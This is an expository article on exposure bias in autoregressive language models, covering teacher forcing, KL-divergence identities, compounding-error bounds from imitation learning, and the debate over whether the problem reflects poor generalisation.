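# Exposure bias in autoregressive sequence models: is the mismatch between training and generation a real problem or a mis-stated one?

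## How sequence models are trained and how they generate

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece based on all the pieces before it. Large language models such as GPT, Claude and Llama generate text this way, as did earlier neural networks that translated sentences and captioned photographs. During training, the model predicts the next piece of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it has partly produced itself. On one account, this difference causes a harm called exposure bias, in which a mistake by the model becomes part of its input and leads to further mistakes because training never included inputs like that. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how large the harm is and whether the training procedure causes it.

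### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

The pieces are tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary, plus a special token that marks the end of a sequence. We write a sequence as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, where the length $T$ is also called the horizon. The tokens before position $t$ form the prefix, $x_{<t}$.

A language model defines a probability for every possible sequence, and nobody could store those probabilities in a table. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words. At 20 words that already allows $10^{80}$ sentences. The chain rule of probability gets round the problem:

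$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This holds for every distribution over sequences, so a model in this form can in principle represent any of them. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this form with models that assume the outputs at different steps are independent.

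A single neural network computes all the factors. It takes a prefix as input and outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In 2015 the network was usually recurrent, meaning that it compressed the prefix into a vector of numbers, called its state, which it updated after each token. Transformers, now the most widely used design, work directly from the tokens in the prefix. The chain rule applies to both. If the task comes with an input, such as an image or a sentence to translate, the network receives it along with the prefix at every step.

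In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model with a toy vocabulary of four words continues the prefix "So long and thanks for". It assigns probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

### Training

Let $P$ stand for the distribution that real text comes from and $Q$ for the model's distribution. Maximum-likelihood training looks for the network weights that make the training sequences as probable as possible under $Q$. In practice this means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, and the logarithm turns the chain rule's product into a sum:

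$$-\log Q(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a sequence from the training data, so the prefix in every term comes from that same sequence. Training on these ground-truth prefixes requires no separate decision because, as Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation*, they are a consequence of maximum likelihood and the chain rule.

In the textbook example, the real next word is "all", so the loss at that position is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82. If the model had put most of its probability on "the", the loss would have been larger, and the update would have moved more probability towards "all". Either way, the next prediction starts from the real text, "So long and thanks for all", regardless of which word the model would have written. Training in which every prediction starts from a ground-truth prefix is called teacher forcing.

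If an engineer replaced a training token in the prefix with the model's own guess but kept the rest of the sentence as the target, the sum of log-probabilities would mix terms from different sequences. It would no longer be the log-probability of the training sentence, so the procedure would not be maximum likelihood, though it may still be useful.

Teacher forcing also lets some networks process every position of a sequence at once during training, because all the prefixes already exist. During generation, they must compute each token before the next. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, mention this difference between training and sampling in PixelRNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel.

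### Generation

To generate a sequence, a program runs the trained network in a loop, starting with a prefix that is either a prompt or a token marking the beginning of a sequence. At each step, the network computes probabilities for the next token from the prefix, a decoding rule picks one token, and the program appends it to the prefix. The loop stops when the rule picks the end token.

There are three common decoding rules. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so "your" would come up about 15 times in 100. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial sequences, extends each by one token, and cuts the list back to $k$.

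Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, so the pair has probability 0.18. Another opening token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9, so that pair has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the first token and misses the more probable pair. Ranzato and colleagues call this by its established name, search error. It is separate from exposure bias because it can happen even when all the model's probabilities are correct. A wider beam reduces search error, but computation grows linearly with the beam width $k$.

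According to Jurafsky and Martin, greedy decoding makes the output of large language models generic and repetitive, so in practice people mostly sample. Plain sampling can produce weird sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that together they come up fairly often. A common remedy is to divide the scores by a "temperature" below 1 before the softmax, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. The decoding rule therefore affects which prefixes the network has to continue, which makes exposure bias harder to measure.

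If the sampler picks "your", the next prefix is "So long and thanks for your", which the training sentence did not contain. This hardly matters, since plenty of other real sentences begin that way. After several hundred generated tokens, though, the prefix is a passage that no person wrote. A passage from a newly published book is also absent from the training data, and a good model should continue it well, so novelty alone is not a problem. The worry is that model-generated prefixes differ systematically from real ones, through small factual errors, odd repetitions or sentences that drift off the subject, and that the network's predictions are worse after such prefixes.

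### Scoring a model on held-out text

The standard test of a language model is its held-out log-likelihood, the log-probability it gives to real sequences from outside its training data. For the three-token sequence "the dog barked", suppose a model gives probability 1/2 to "the", 1/4 to "dog" after "the", and 1/8 to "barked" after "the dog". By the chain rule, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these, 1/64, so its log-probability is −4.16 using the natural logarithm.

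Longer texts have lower probabilities because more factors are multiplied together, so researchers usually report perplexity, which corrects for length. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. The average here is −4.16 / 3 = −1.39, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or about 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four candidates at every step would score the same. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way.

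Perplexity depends on the task as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues report a perplexity of about 7 for image captioning and about 1.1 for parsing, in which the network outputs a sentence's grammatical structure as a sequence. A photograph has many acceptable captions, while most sentences have only one correct parse.

The test, like training, uses real prefixes. To get the 1/4 for "dog", the evaluator supplies "the" from the real sentence, whatever the model would have written there, so the model never continues its own output during the calculation.

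### Two ways to measure the distance from real text

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The forward KL divergence from the data to the model is the average, over real sequences, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

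Apply the chain rule to both $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, and the logarithm of the ratio splits into one term per position. Averaging each term gives an identity on which much of the dispute turns:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The divergence between the true distribution over whole sequences and the model's is exactly a sum with one term per position. Each term is the average divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's, taken over prefixes as they occur in real text.

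This is also what training minimises. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) writes the maximum-likelihood loss as an average of $-\log Q(x)$ over real sequences. That average equals the forward KL divergence plus the entropy of $P$, which is the uncertainty in the text itself. The model's weights don't affect the entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the divergence. Because of this entropy, even a perfect captioning model would have a perplexity above 1.

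Both camps can find support in the identity. Its left side compares whole sequences, so plain sampling from a model that drives it to zero reproduces the distribution of real text exactly. Model prefixes and real prefixes would then follow the same distribution, which would remove the mismatch. But no model reaches zero in practice, and the right side contains only real prefixes. However badly the model continues a prefix, the error counts little if that prefix is rare in real text and not at all if it never occurs there.

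The reverse KL divergence swaps the roles of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Now the prefixes come from the model, so its errors count in proportion to how often its own output leads to them.

A two-token language with the letters a and b makes the difference visible. Real sequences begin with b one time in 100, but the model begins with b one time in 10. After a, the model's probabilities are correct. After b, the true next letter is a with probability 0.9, and the model gives a only 0.1. That last error measures 1.76 in either direction, but the two divergences weight it differently:

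| | From the first token | From the second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.089 |
| Reverse KL | 0.144 | 0.176 | 0.320 |

The mistake after b counts ten times as much in the reverse divergence, because the model generates b ten times as often as it occurs in real text.

Reverse KL is much harder to use for training than forward KL, which needs only examples from $P$. Reverse KL requires the true probability, under $P$, of text the model generates, and a collection of real documents doesn't provide that.

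### Where the names come from

Teacher forcing is much older than the dispute over exposure bias. Lamb and colleagues trace the term to Williams and Zipser (1989), *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, but it was in use slightly earlier. Pearlmutter (1988), in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, credits Williams and Zipser with the technique and cites their report that it radically improved learning time. It was then a way to speed up training by setting a network's units to the desired values while the network ran. Later work on recurrent networks used the term for maximum-likelihood training in general.

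In June 2015, Bengio and colleagues brought to text generation the argument that this training leaves a model unprepared for its own output. They argued that an early mistake can put the network into a state unlike any it had during training, where it makes further bad choices. They noted that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already seen the same discrepancy. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes.

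Ranzato and colleagues introduced the term "exposure bias" in November of that year for the discrepancy between training and generation, and added that errors would quickly accumulate as a result. By that definition, every teacher-forced model has exposure bias, which leaves nothing to debate. The term is more useful as a name for the harm, which may or may not occur in a given model. Schmidt makes a similar distinction, calling teacher forcing the cause, "if any", and exposure bias the symptom, and observes that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

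The model is given real prefixes during training but continues from its own during generation. Researchers still disagree about how much this difference worsens the output and whether the damage grows with the horizon $T$. Another open question is whether errors in generated text come from teacher forcing, how the model generalises, the choice of forward KL as the training objective, or what the network learned during training.

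## The view that errors feed on errors

On this view, a single wrong token can spoil the rest of a text because it makes the prefix unlike those in the training data. The model predicts less well after such a prefix, so another wrong token becomes more likely, and each error takes the prefix further from anything a person would write.

Bengio and colleagues compared this to a known weakness of methods that draw one variable at a time and cannot revise earlier draws. They noted that beam search helps only a little, because with a recurrent network it can keep only a few alternatives open. Ranzato and colleagues said that the mismatch makes generation "very brittle". Both papers offered this as an explanation and then proposed remedies.

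The damage keeps growing only if a wrong token raises the model's error rate and the rate stays high. If the rate soon returned to normal, the wrong token would cause only a few extra errors.

### Text generation as imitation

Robotics researchers had met the problem long before. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learns to stop a car at a yellow light. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly, and the program comes to rely on it. If the program then brakes once by mistake on the road, that action becomes an input to its next decision, so it keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues trace the first observation of this kind of feedback to Pomerleau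 (1989).

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, translate text generation into the same terms:

| Imitation learning | Text generation |
|---|---|
| State | Prefix |
| Action | Next token |
| Policy, the rule for choosing actions | Language model |
| Expert | The source of real text |
| Effect of an action on the state | The token joins the end of the prefix |
| Behaviour cloning | Teacher forcing |
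| Running the policy | Generating text |

Behaviour cloning trains a classifier to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, as if the states were independent examples. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's action, this is the same procedure as teacher forcing.

The translation is close but not perfect. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer back and soon show no trace of the mistake, but a text generator can't delete a token, so it can only recover by continuing sensibly with the mistake still in the prefix. The theory below also assumes that the expert has one right action in each state, while a writer usually has many acceptable next words.

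### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the feedback can get. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learner's is $\hat\pi$. In the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$, averaged over the steps. Then

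$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Attia and Dayan (2018), in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, reproduce the proof line by line. It is easiest to follow if every departure from the expert's action costs 1 and the expert therefore pays nothing:

1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner errs at step $t$ in a state the expert has reached. These probabilities average to $\varepsilon$.
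2. Start the learner and the expert in the same state. Until the learner's first mistake, both pass through the same states, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$.
3. The probability of at least one mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.
4. Nobody knows what the learner does after a mistake, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every later step. The expected cost at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$.
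5. That sum is never more than $T\varepsilon$, and there are $T$ steps, so the total is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a learner whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make $T\varepsilon = 1$ mistake on average. The bound allows 100 mistakes, one at every step, so it rules out nothing for these numbers. It is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$.

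Still, nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions, because some problems reach it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, report that in a small example from the earlier paper the learner's total cost is

$$J(\hat\pi) = (1 - \varepsilon T)\,J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In other words, the learner does as well as the expert with probability $1 - \varepsilon T$ and otherwise makes $T$ mistakes. This can happen when a road forks at the first step and the expert always turns left. The learner copies the expert perfectly on the left-hand road but gets every step wrong on the right-hand road, which the recordings don't cover. If the learner turns right with probability $\varepsilon T$, its error rate in the expert's states is $\varepsilon T$ at the first step and zero afterwards, which averages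 to $\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it turns right one time in ten and makes 100 mistakes when it does, so it makes 10 on average. An evaluator who tested it only in the expert's states would expect 0.1.

In the fork example, all the risk is in one step. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps and never recovers from its first mistake, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average, well short of 100 but far more than 1.

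Ross and colleagues also quote a formula that Kääriäinen derived in 2006 for a sequence-prediction problem. A model with error rate $\varepsilon$ on correct prefixes makes this many mistakes, on average, when it runs on its own output:

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this comes to about 29. The count is the same for a very simple language in which every sequence is a single letter, a or b, repeated. The model sees the opening letter and then copies the previous letter correctly 99 times in 100. After an error, it keeps copying the wrong letter until another error switches it back.

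Those 29 tokens count as mistakes when compared with the original sequence. But the model's chance of a slip never rises above 1%, so it copies just as well after a mistake as before. Errors can therefore pile up even when unfamiliar prefixes don't make the model's predictions any worse. Anyone who counts errors in generated text has to decide whether to compare each token with a fixed reference text or with what a good writer would write next, given the prefix as it stands.

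### When the worst case applies

Spencer, Bagnell and colleagues asked when behaviour cloning does this badly. If the class of models is well-specified, meaning that it contains the expert's policy, enough data can drive $\varepsilon$ to zero, leaving no error to compound. The quadratic growth in total error is unavoidable when the class is misspecified, so some error always remains, and the learner's errors lead it into states that the expert never visits. More ordinary recordings of the expert don't help in that case, because none of them shows how to recover from those states.

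They also describe a middle case, in which the class is misspecified but the expert visits every state now and then. Suppose the learner is never more than $C$ times as likely as the expert to be in a given state, and a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Then the total cost of behaviour cloning exceeds the expert's by at most $TCu\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $C = 5$ and $u = 1$, this bound is 5, compared with 100 for the general bound.

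It isn't obvious where language belongs. People make typos, contradict themselves and correct themselves in print, so a large collection of text contains examples of recovery. But each state is a whole prefix, and small differences in token probability multiply over its length. If a model is 5% more likely than a human writer to choose each token of some passage, then after 100 tokens it is about 130 times as likely to have produced the passage. So $C$ could be enormous for long texts even when the model is good.

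Even in robotics, the worst case is less common than one might expect from the theorem. When Spencer and colleagues ran plain behaviour cloning on the field's usual benchmarks, without restricting the class of models, it gave excellent results. They thought the benchmarks were too easy and pointed to reports from self-driving projects, where programs that predicted held-out driving well failed badly on the road. But the benchmark results could equally mean that errors compound only under special conditions, and later theorists have proved bounds that grow more slowly with $T$ under different assumptions.

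### Asking the expert again

If the learner fails because its training data left out the states it gets itself into, then the natural remedy is to add those states, with the right action for each. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed methods that hand control from the expert to the learner gradually. One of them trains a separate policy for every time step, which is impractical when $T$ is large. Ross and colleagues replaced this with a simpler procedure, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

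1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and go back to step 2.

In the early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, because a poor first policy may reach states that a better one never would. After enough rounds, the procedure keeps the policy that does best in validation.

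If the learner's error rate in its own states is $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, with $u$ as above. The bound comes from starting with the expert in control of all $T$ steps and handing them to the learner one at a time, from the first step to the last. Each of the $T$ handovers adds at most $u$ times the probability of a mistake at that step. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, $u$ is at most 1, so a 1% error rate over 100 steps means one expected mistake. The constant $u$ also stays small if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If even the expert could not recover, as when a car has gone over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic bound returns.

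This $\varepsilon$ also differs from the earlier one. DAgger trains one policy to do well across a wider range of states, where a misspecified model may have a higher error rate than on the expert's recordings alone. The theory requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ and assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition, where a program reads a word letter by letter and uses its earlier guesses as input. Handwriting suits the method because the correct letter at each position stays the same whatever the program guessed before, so the labels already exist. In text generation, the right next word depends on the words the model has just written. Ranzato and colleagues considered this the main obstacle to using DAgger for text, since there is generally no feasible way to compute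 the best next word after every sequence the model might produce.

In their example, the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the training sentence is "walk", so a procedure that keeps the recorded words as targets teaches the model to write "I took a walk walk". Scheduled sampling, Bengio and colleagues' remedy, keeps the recorded words as targets. DAgger would need somebody to read every such prefix and supply a sensible next word, in every round.

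### Carrying the bound over to language

Arora and colleagues used the analysis to define error accumulation in text as something measurable. Their loss for a single prefix is the KL divergence from the true next-token probabilities to the model's. Averaged over real prefixes and over the $T$ positions, it gives the per-step error $\varepsilon$, so by the chain-rule identity $T\varepsilon$ is the forward KL divergence between whole sequences. The regret is the sum in that identity with the prefixes taken from the model's own output under some decoding rule $F$:

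$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim Q_F}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Regret is the model's loss minus the loss of a perfect model, which is zero, so regret equals the model's loss. It combines the two divergences between sequences by taking prefixes from the model, as reverse KL does, and computing a forward KL at each step.

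From these quantities they build two measures for the first $l$ tokens. Accumulated error, AccErr, is the regret divided by the per-step error, both computed up to length $l$. Excess error is the percentage by which the regret exceeds $l\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{AccErr}(l) = \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\le l}}{\varepsilon_{\le l}} \qquad\qquad \%\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l) = 100 \times \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\le l} - l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}$$

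If a model has a per-step error of 0.01 over 100 tokens and a regret of 1.5, its AccErr is 150 and its excess error is 50%. A model that predicts equally well after both kinds of prefix has an AccErr equal to the number of tokens, $l$, and no excess error. They treat faster-than-linear growth in AccErr as a sign of exposure bias, and report it in text from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

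They take over the range from imitation learning as well:

$$T\varepsilon \le \mathcal{R} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

At 100 tokens, this would put the excess error between 0 and 9,900%. Neither end of the range is safe.

The upper bound fails because step 4 of the proof holds only if the loss at each step is at most 1, and KL divergence has no maximum. The two-letter language from the previous section is a counterexample. Its model begins with b ten times too often and predicts badly after b. The model's forward KL, $T\varepsilon$, is 0.089, so with $T = 2$ the bound allows a regret of at most 0.178. The actual regret under plain sampling is 0.071 from the first token plus $0.1 \times 1.76$ from the second, or 0.247.

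Arora and colleagues do assume that their loss is an upper bound on some loss between 0 and 1. That would let $T^2\varepsilon$ limit the capped loss, but not the KL loss that they put into the regret. The assumption is also doubtful. Suppose the true probabilities of two tokens are 50% and 50%, and the model gives them 55% and 45%. Even if the model's choices were paired with the writer's to agree as often as possible, they would differ at least 5% of the time, yet the KL divergence is only 0.005, a tenth of that rate.

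The proof works for text if total variation distance replaces KL divergence on both sides of the quadratic bound. Total variation distance is the smallest rate at which draws from two distributions can disagree, 5% in that example, and it never exceeds 1. However, a low KL divergence does not guarantee an equally low total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, a per-step KL of 0.01 ensures only that the average total variation is at most about 0.07. Over 100 tokens, the bound is then about 700, although the total cannot exceed 100.

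The lower end of the range assumes that a model never does better on its own prefixes than on real ones. Arora and colleagues describe it as the case without accumulation, but the regret can fall below it. This happens in the two-letter language if we swap the two frequencies, so that real sequences begin with b one time in 10 and the model's one time in 100. The model still predicts badly after b, but its own sequences now rarely begin with it. Its regret is 0.162 and $T\varepsilon$ is 0.320, which makes the excess error about −49%. Something similar could happen in real text if a model kept to plain sentences and familiar subjects, where its predictions are good, and rarely wrote passages it continues badly. An excess error near zero could then mean either that the model predicts well after its own mistakes or that easy prefixes have offset the harm from bad ones.

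## The view that the problem is generalisation, not the training procedure

In October 2019 Florian Schmidt, a researcher at ETH Zürich, argued against critics of teacher forcing that a model goes wrong when continuing its own output because it has failed to generalise beyond its training sentences, not because it was trained on real prefixes.

### From the chain rule to Proposition 1

Maximising likelihood under the chain rule means conditioning each prediction on the ground-truth prefix, so someone who cares only about likelihood never needs the model to continue its own output, in training or in testing.

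A model with enough capacity can also match its training data under the procedure that critics object to. In the extreme case, a network memorises a million different sentences written by people and gives each a probability of one in a million. It then generates only those sentences, so every prefix it produces is a training prefix. It has no exposure bias, but it is useless because it can never write anything new.

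The problem can arise only when the model gives probability to sentences outside the training set, and someone must then decide which of those sentences are good. Schmidt's Proposition 1 therefore defines exposure bias as a lack of generalisation by some measure other than likelihood, though people usually don't state which measure they are using. For example, a reader who complains that a generated story drifts off topic is judging it by coherence, which is not part of the training loss.

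Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek (2018) had already described exposure bias in similar terms in *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models*. They doubted that networks generalise well beyond the real sentences they train on, which are a sparse sample of all possible sentences.

The weak point is the appeal to capacity. A network too small to fit its training text makes mistakes even on sentences it has trained on, and calling those mistakes a failure of generalisation stretches the term. He et al. mention, for a different purpose, a model that ignores the prefix and picks words by their overall frequency. It writes gibberish, yet it predicts new text about as accurately as its training text. Schmidt's premise also leaves out the misspecified case, where imitation-learning theorists found that errors compound most.

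### Four generated sentences

Test likelihood falls short as a measure of whether a model generalises because it can't distinguish a malformed sentence from a good one that is missing from the test set. Schmidt explains this with a picture of four generated sentences.

Suppose the test set contains "the cat slept on the sofa" but neither "the dog slept on the sofa" nor "the dog slept on the the". One model gives the grammatical dog sentence a probability of 0.001 and the ungrammatical one zero. A second model swaps these two probabilities but gives every other sentence the same probability as the first. Both models get the same test score, because the score uses only the probabilities of sentences in the test set.

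Real networks rarely make a mistake in such isolation. One that gives too much probability to "the the" here will probably do so elsewhere, which leaves less for test sentences but increases their loss only slightly. If a tenth of a model's output is gibberish, nine tenths of the probability is left for everything else, so the loss on a test sentence rises by at most $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105, however long the sentence is.

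Schmidt therefore proposes unconditional generation, in which the model writes sentences with no input, as the basic test of generalisation. In translation, the source sentence largely determines what to write, so it can help a system recover after a bad word. Schmidt, Mandt and Hofmann had argued in August 2019, in *Autoregressive Text Generation Beyond Feedback Loops*, that exposure bias is stronger when a model has little information besides its previous words.

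That earlier paper treated exposure bias as real and tried to remove it by using a network whose internal state never receives the generated words. It also compared generated text with real text on measures other than likelihood. In 100,000 sentences from an ordinary recurrent network, 0.78% of tokens were repetitions, compared with 0.17% in real text and 0.35% for the new design. The new design differed from the ordinary network in several ways, so the improvement doesn't establish that feeding words back caused the repetitions.

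The same experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. Schmidt and colleagues also tested SeqGAN, a generator trained to produce text that a second network classifies as real. After 20 passes through the data, its sentences were much more predictable to a separate language model than those of the recurrent network, which is a common sign of fluency. But only 58% of them were unique, compared with 99% for real text, and they were about three words too short.

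### Sampling between the truth and the model

Schmidt's remedy builds on Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, who describe several training methods as versions of one procedure. A sampler produces a sentence $y$ that may differ from the real sentence $x$, and the update then raises the model's probability of $y$. For a single token, the sampler's probabilities are

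$$S(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{\alpha \log Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + R(y_t, x_t)}{\alpha + \beta}\right\}$$

The reward $R$ measures how well the sampled token matches the real one. The weight $\alpha$ pulls the sampler towards the model's own predictions, and $\beta$ makes its choices more random. Different settings give familiar methods:

- Maximum likelihood results if $\alpha$ is close to zero and any departure from the real sentence earns a reward of minus infinity. The sampler then always returns the real sentence. Tan and colleagues think this makes the model brittle, because it never explores anything outside the training set.
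- With $\alpha$ close to zero and a graded reward, the sampler ignores the model and returns altered versions of the real sentence. This is reward-augmented maximum likelihood, or RAML, which Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues introduced in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016).
- With a very large $\alpha$, the reward stops mattering and the sampler returns the model's own text.

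Schmidt uses a setting between the real sentence and the model's text. His reward is the similarity between the embeddings of the model's word and the real word. Embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways.

Suppose the training sentence is "I took a long walk". After "I took a", the model gives probability 0.3 to "long", 0.5 to "short" and 0.2 to "the", and their similarities to "long" are 1, 0.7 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0$, the sampler picks "long" 72.5% of the time, "short" 27% and "the" 0.5%. If it picks "short", that word is both the target and part of the next prefix, so the model can train on the whole sentence "I took a short walk". Scheduled sampling would keep "long" as the target.

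The reward supplies the measure that, according to Proposition 1, is usually missing. It scores an unseen sentence by how closely its words resemble those of a real one, which is a rough test. For example, "I took a long swim" would score highly even if the task were to translate a sentence about a walk.

Schmidt used a GRU (a type of recurrent network) with 256 units and one million sentences from BooksCorpus, a collection of novels. Some models also had a latent variable, a vector of random numbers that the model draws for each sentence and can use to choose the sentence's topic. The table gives the average negative log-probability of a test sentence, so lower is better.

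| Model and training method | Test loss per sentence |
|---|---|
| Language model, maximum likelihood | 53.01 |
| Language model, scheduled sampling | 52.90 |
| Language model, RAML | 52.86 |
| Language model, Schmidt's sampler | 52.87 |
| Latent-variable model, plain | 52.66 |
| Latent-variable model, RAML | 52.56 |
| Latent-variable model, Schmidt's sampler | 52.54 |

All the methods that alter training sentences beat the plain model slightly. Schmidt's sampler improved the language model by 0.14. In natural-log units, that makes a test sentence about 15% more probable, or lowers perplexity by about 1% if the sentence has 14 tokens. Adding the latent variable alone helped more than twice as much.

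As test loss fell, training loss rose. Regularisation has this effect because it stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, which helps it do better on new data. The result therefore fits the claim that these methods improve generalisation. But the result is about likelihood, and Proposition 1 concerns some other measure. Eliminating gibberish from a tenth of the output would lower the loss by at most 0.105, roughly the reduction scheduled sampling achieved here. Differences of this size are compatible with much better generated text or with no improvement at all, and Schmidt grants that human evaluation is still needed.

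### Does the model need to see its own mistakes?

RAML, which doesn't use the model's predictions, did as well as Schmidt's sampler. If these methods worked by exposing the model to its own mistakes, RAML should have done worse.

Norouzi and colleagues designed RAML for a different purpose. Maximum likelihood treats every output except the correct one as equally wrong, so a translation with one poor word gets no more credit than nonsense. RAML randomly alters the correct output, with larger changes less likely, and trains on the result as usual. A temperature setting controls how much RAML changes the output.

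In speech recognition, RAML lowered the error rate on a standard set of recordings from 22.18% to 19.89%. At the best temperature, almost every training target contained errors, often five to nine in a sequence of 20 speech sounds. In English-to-French translation, where the errors were random word substitutions, RAML raised the average BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 36.50 to 36.91.

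Random sounds and words are a poor imitation of a trained model's mistakes, but RAML puts the altered tokens into the prefix, so it might still teach a general ability to continue after an error. A faster variant by Elbayad and colleagues, which they call "lazy", alters only the targets, which helps to separate the two explanations. After "I took a", the model may have to predict "short", but the next prediction still starts from "I took a long". The model never sees a wrong prefix and only learns to spread some probability over alternatives.

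They tested both versions on photo captions using CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. Maximum likelihood scored 93.59. With substitute words drawn from captions in the same training batch, RAML-style training scored 96.53 and the lazy version 96.65, so altering the prefixes added nothing. With substitutes from the whole vocabulary, RAML-style training scored 96.37 and the lazy version 94.26, only about a quarter of the gain over maximum likelihood. Regularisation therefore seems to explain the whole benefit when substitutes come from the same batch, but not when they come from the whole vocabulary. For a stronger network that could attend to different parts of the photo, none of these four methods changed the score by more than half a point.

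If RAML helps mainly as a regulariser, its advantage should shrink as the training set grows, and it could eventually do harm. For example, if a language has 90% a's and 10% b's, swapping one letter in ten at random for the other would lead the model to learn frequencies of 82% and 18%, no matter how much text it was trained on. *Softmax Q-Distribution Estimation for Structured Prediction* (2017) criticises RAML's behaviour with unlimited data on related grounds and proposes a corrected version.

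### One fact or two?

Researchers haven't settled whether poor generalisation and the prefix mismatch are the same problem. *VPG* (2026), a paper on image and video generation, still lists generalisation and error accumulation as separate ways to study how severe exposure bias is.

He et al. object that Schmidt gives no operational definition or metric. Arora et al. add that Schmidt neither formalises exposure bias nor shows experimentally that it is linked to the generalisation gap. Both complaints are fair, since nobody can test for a lack of generalisation without first choosing how to measure it.

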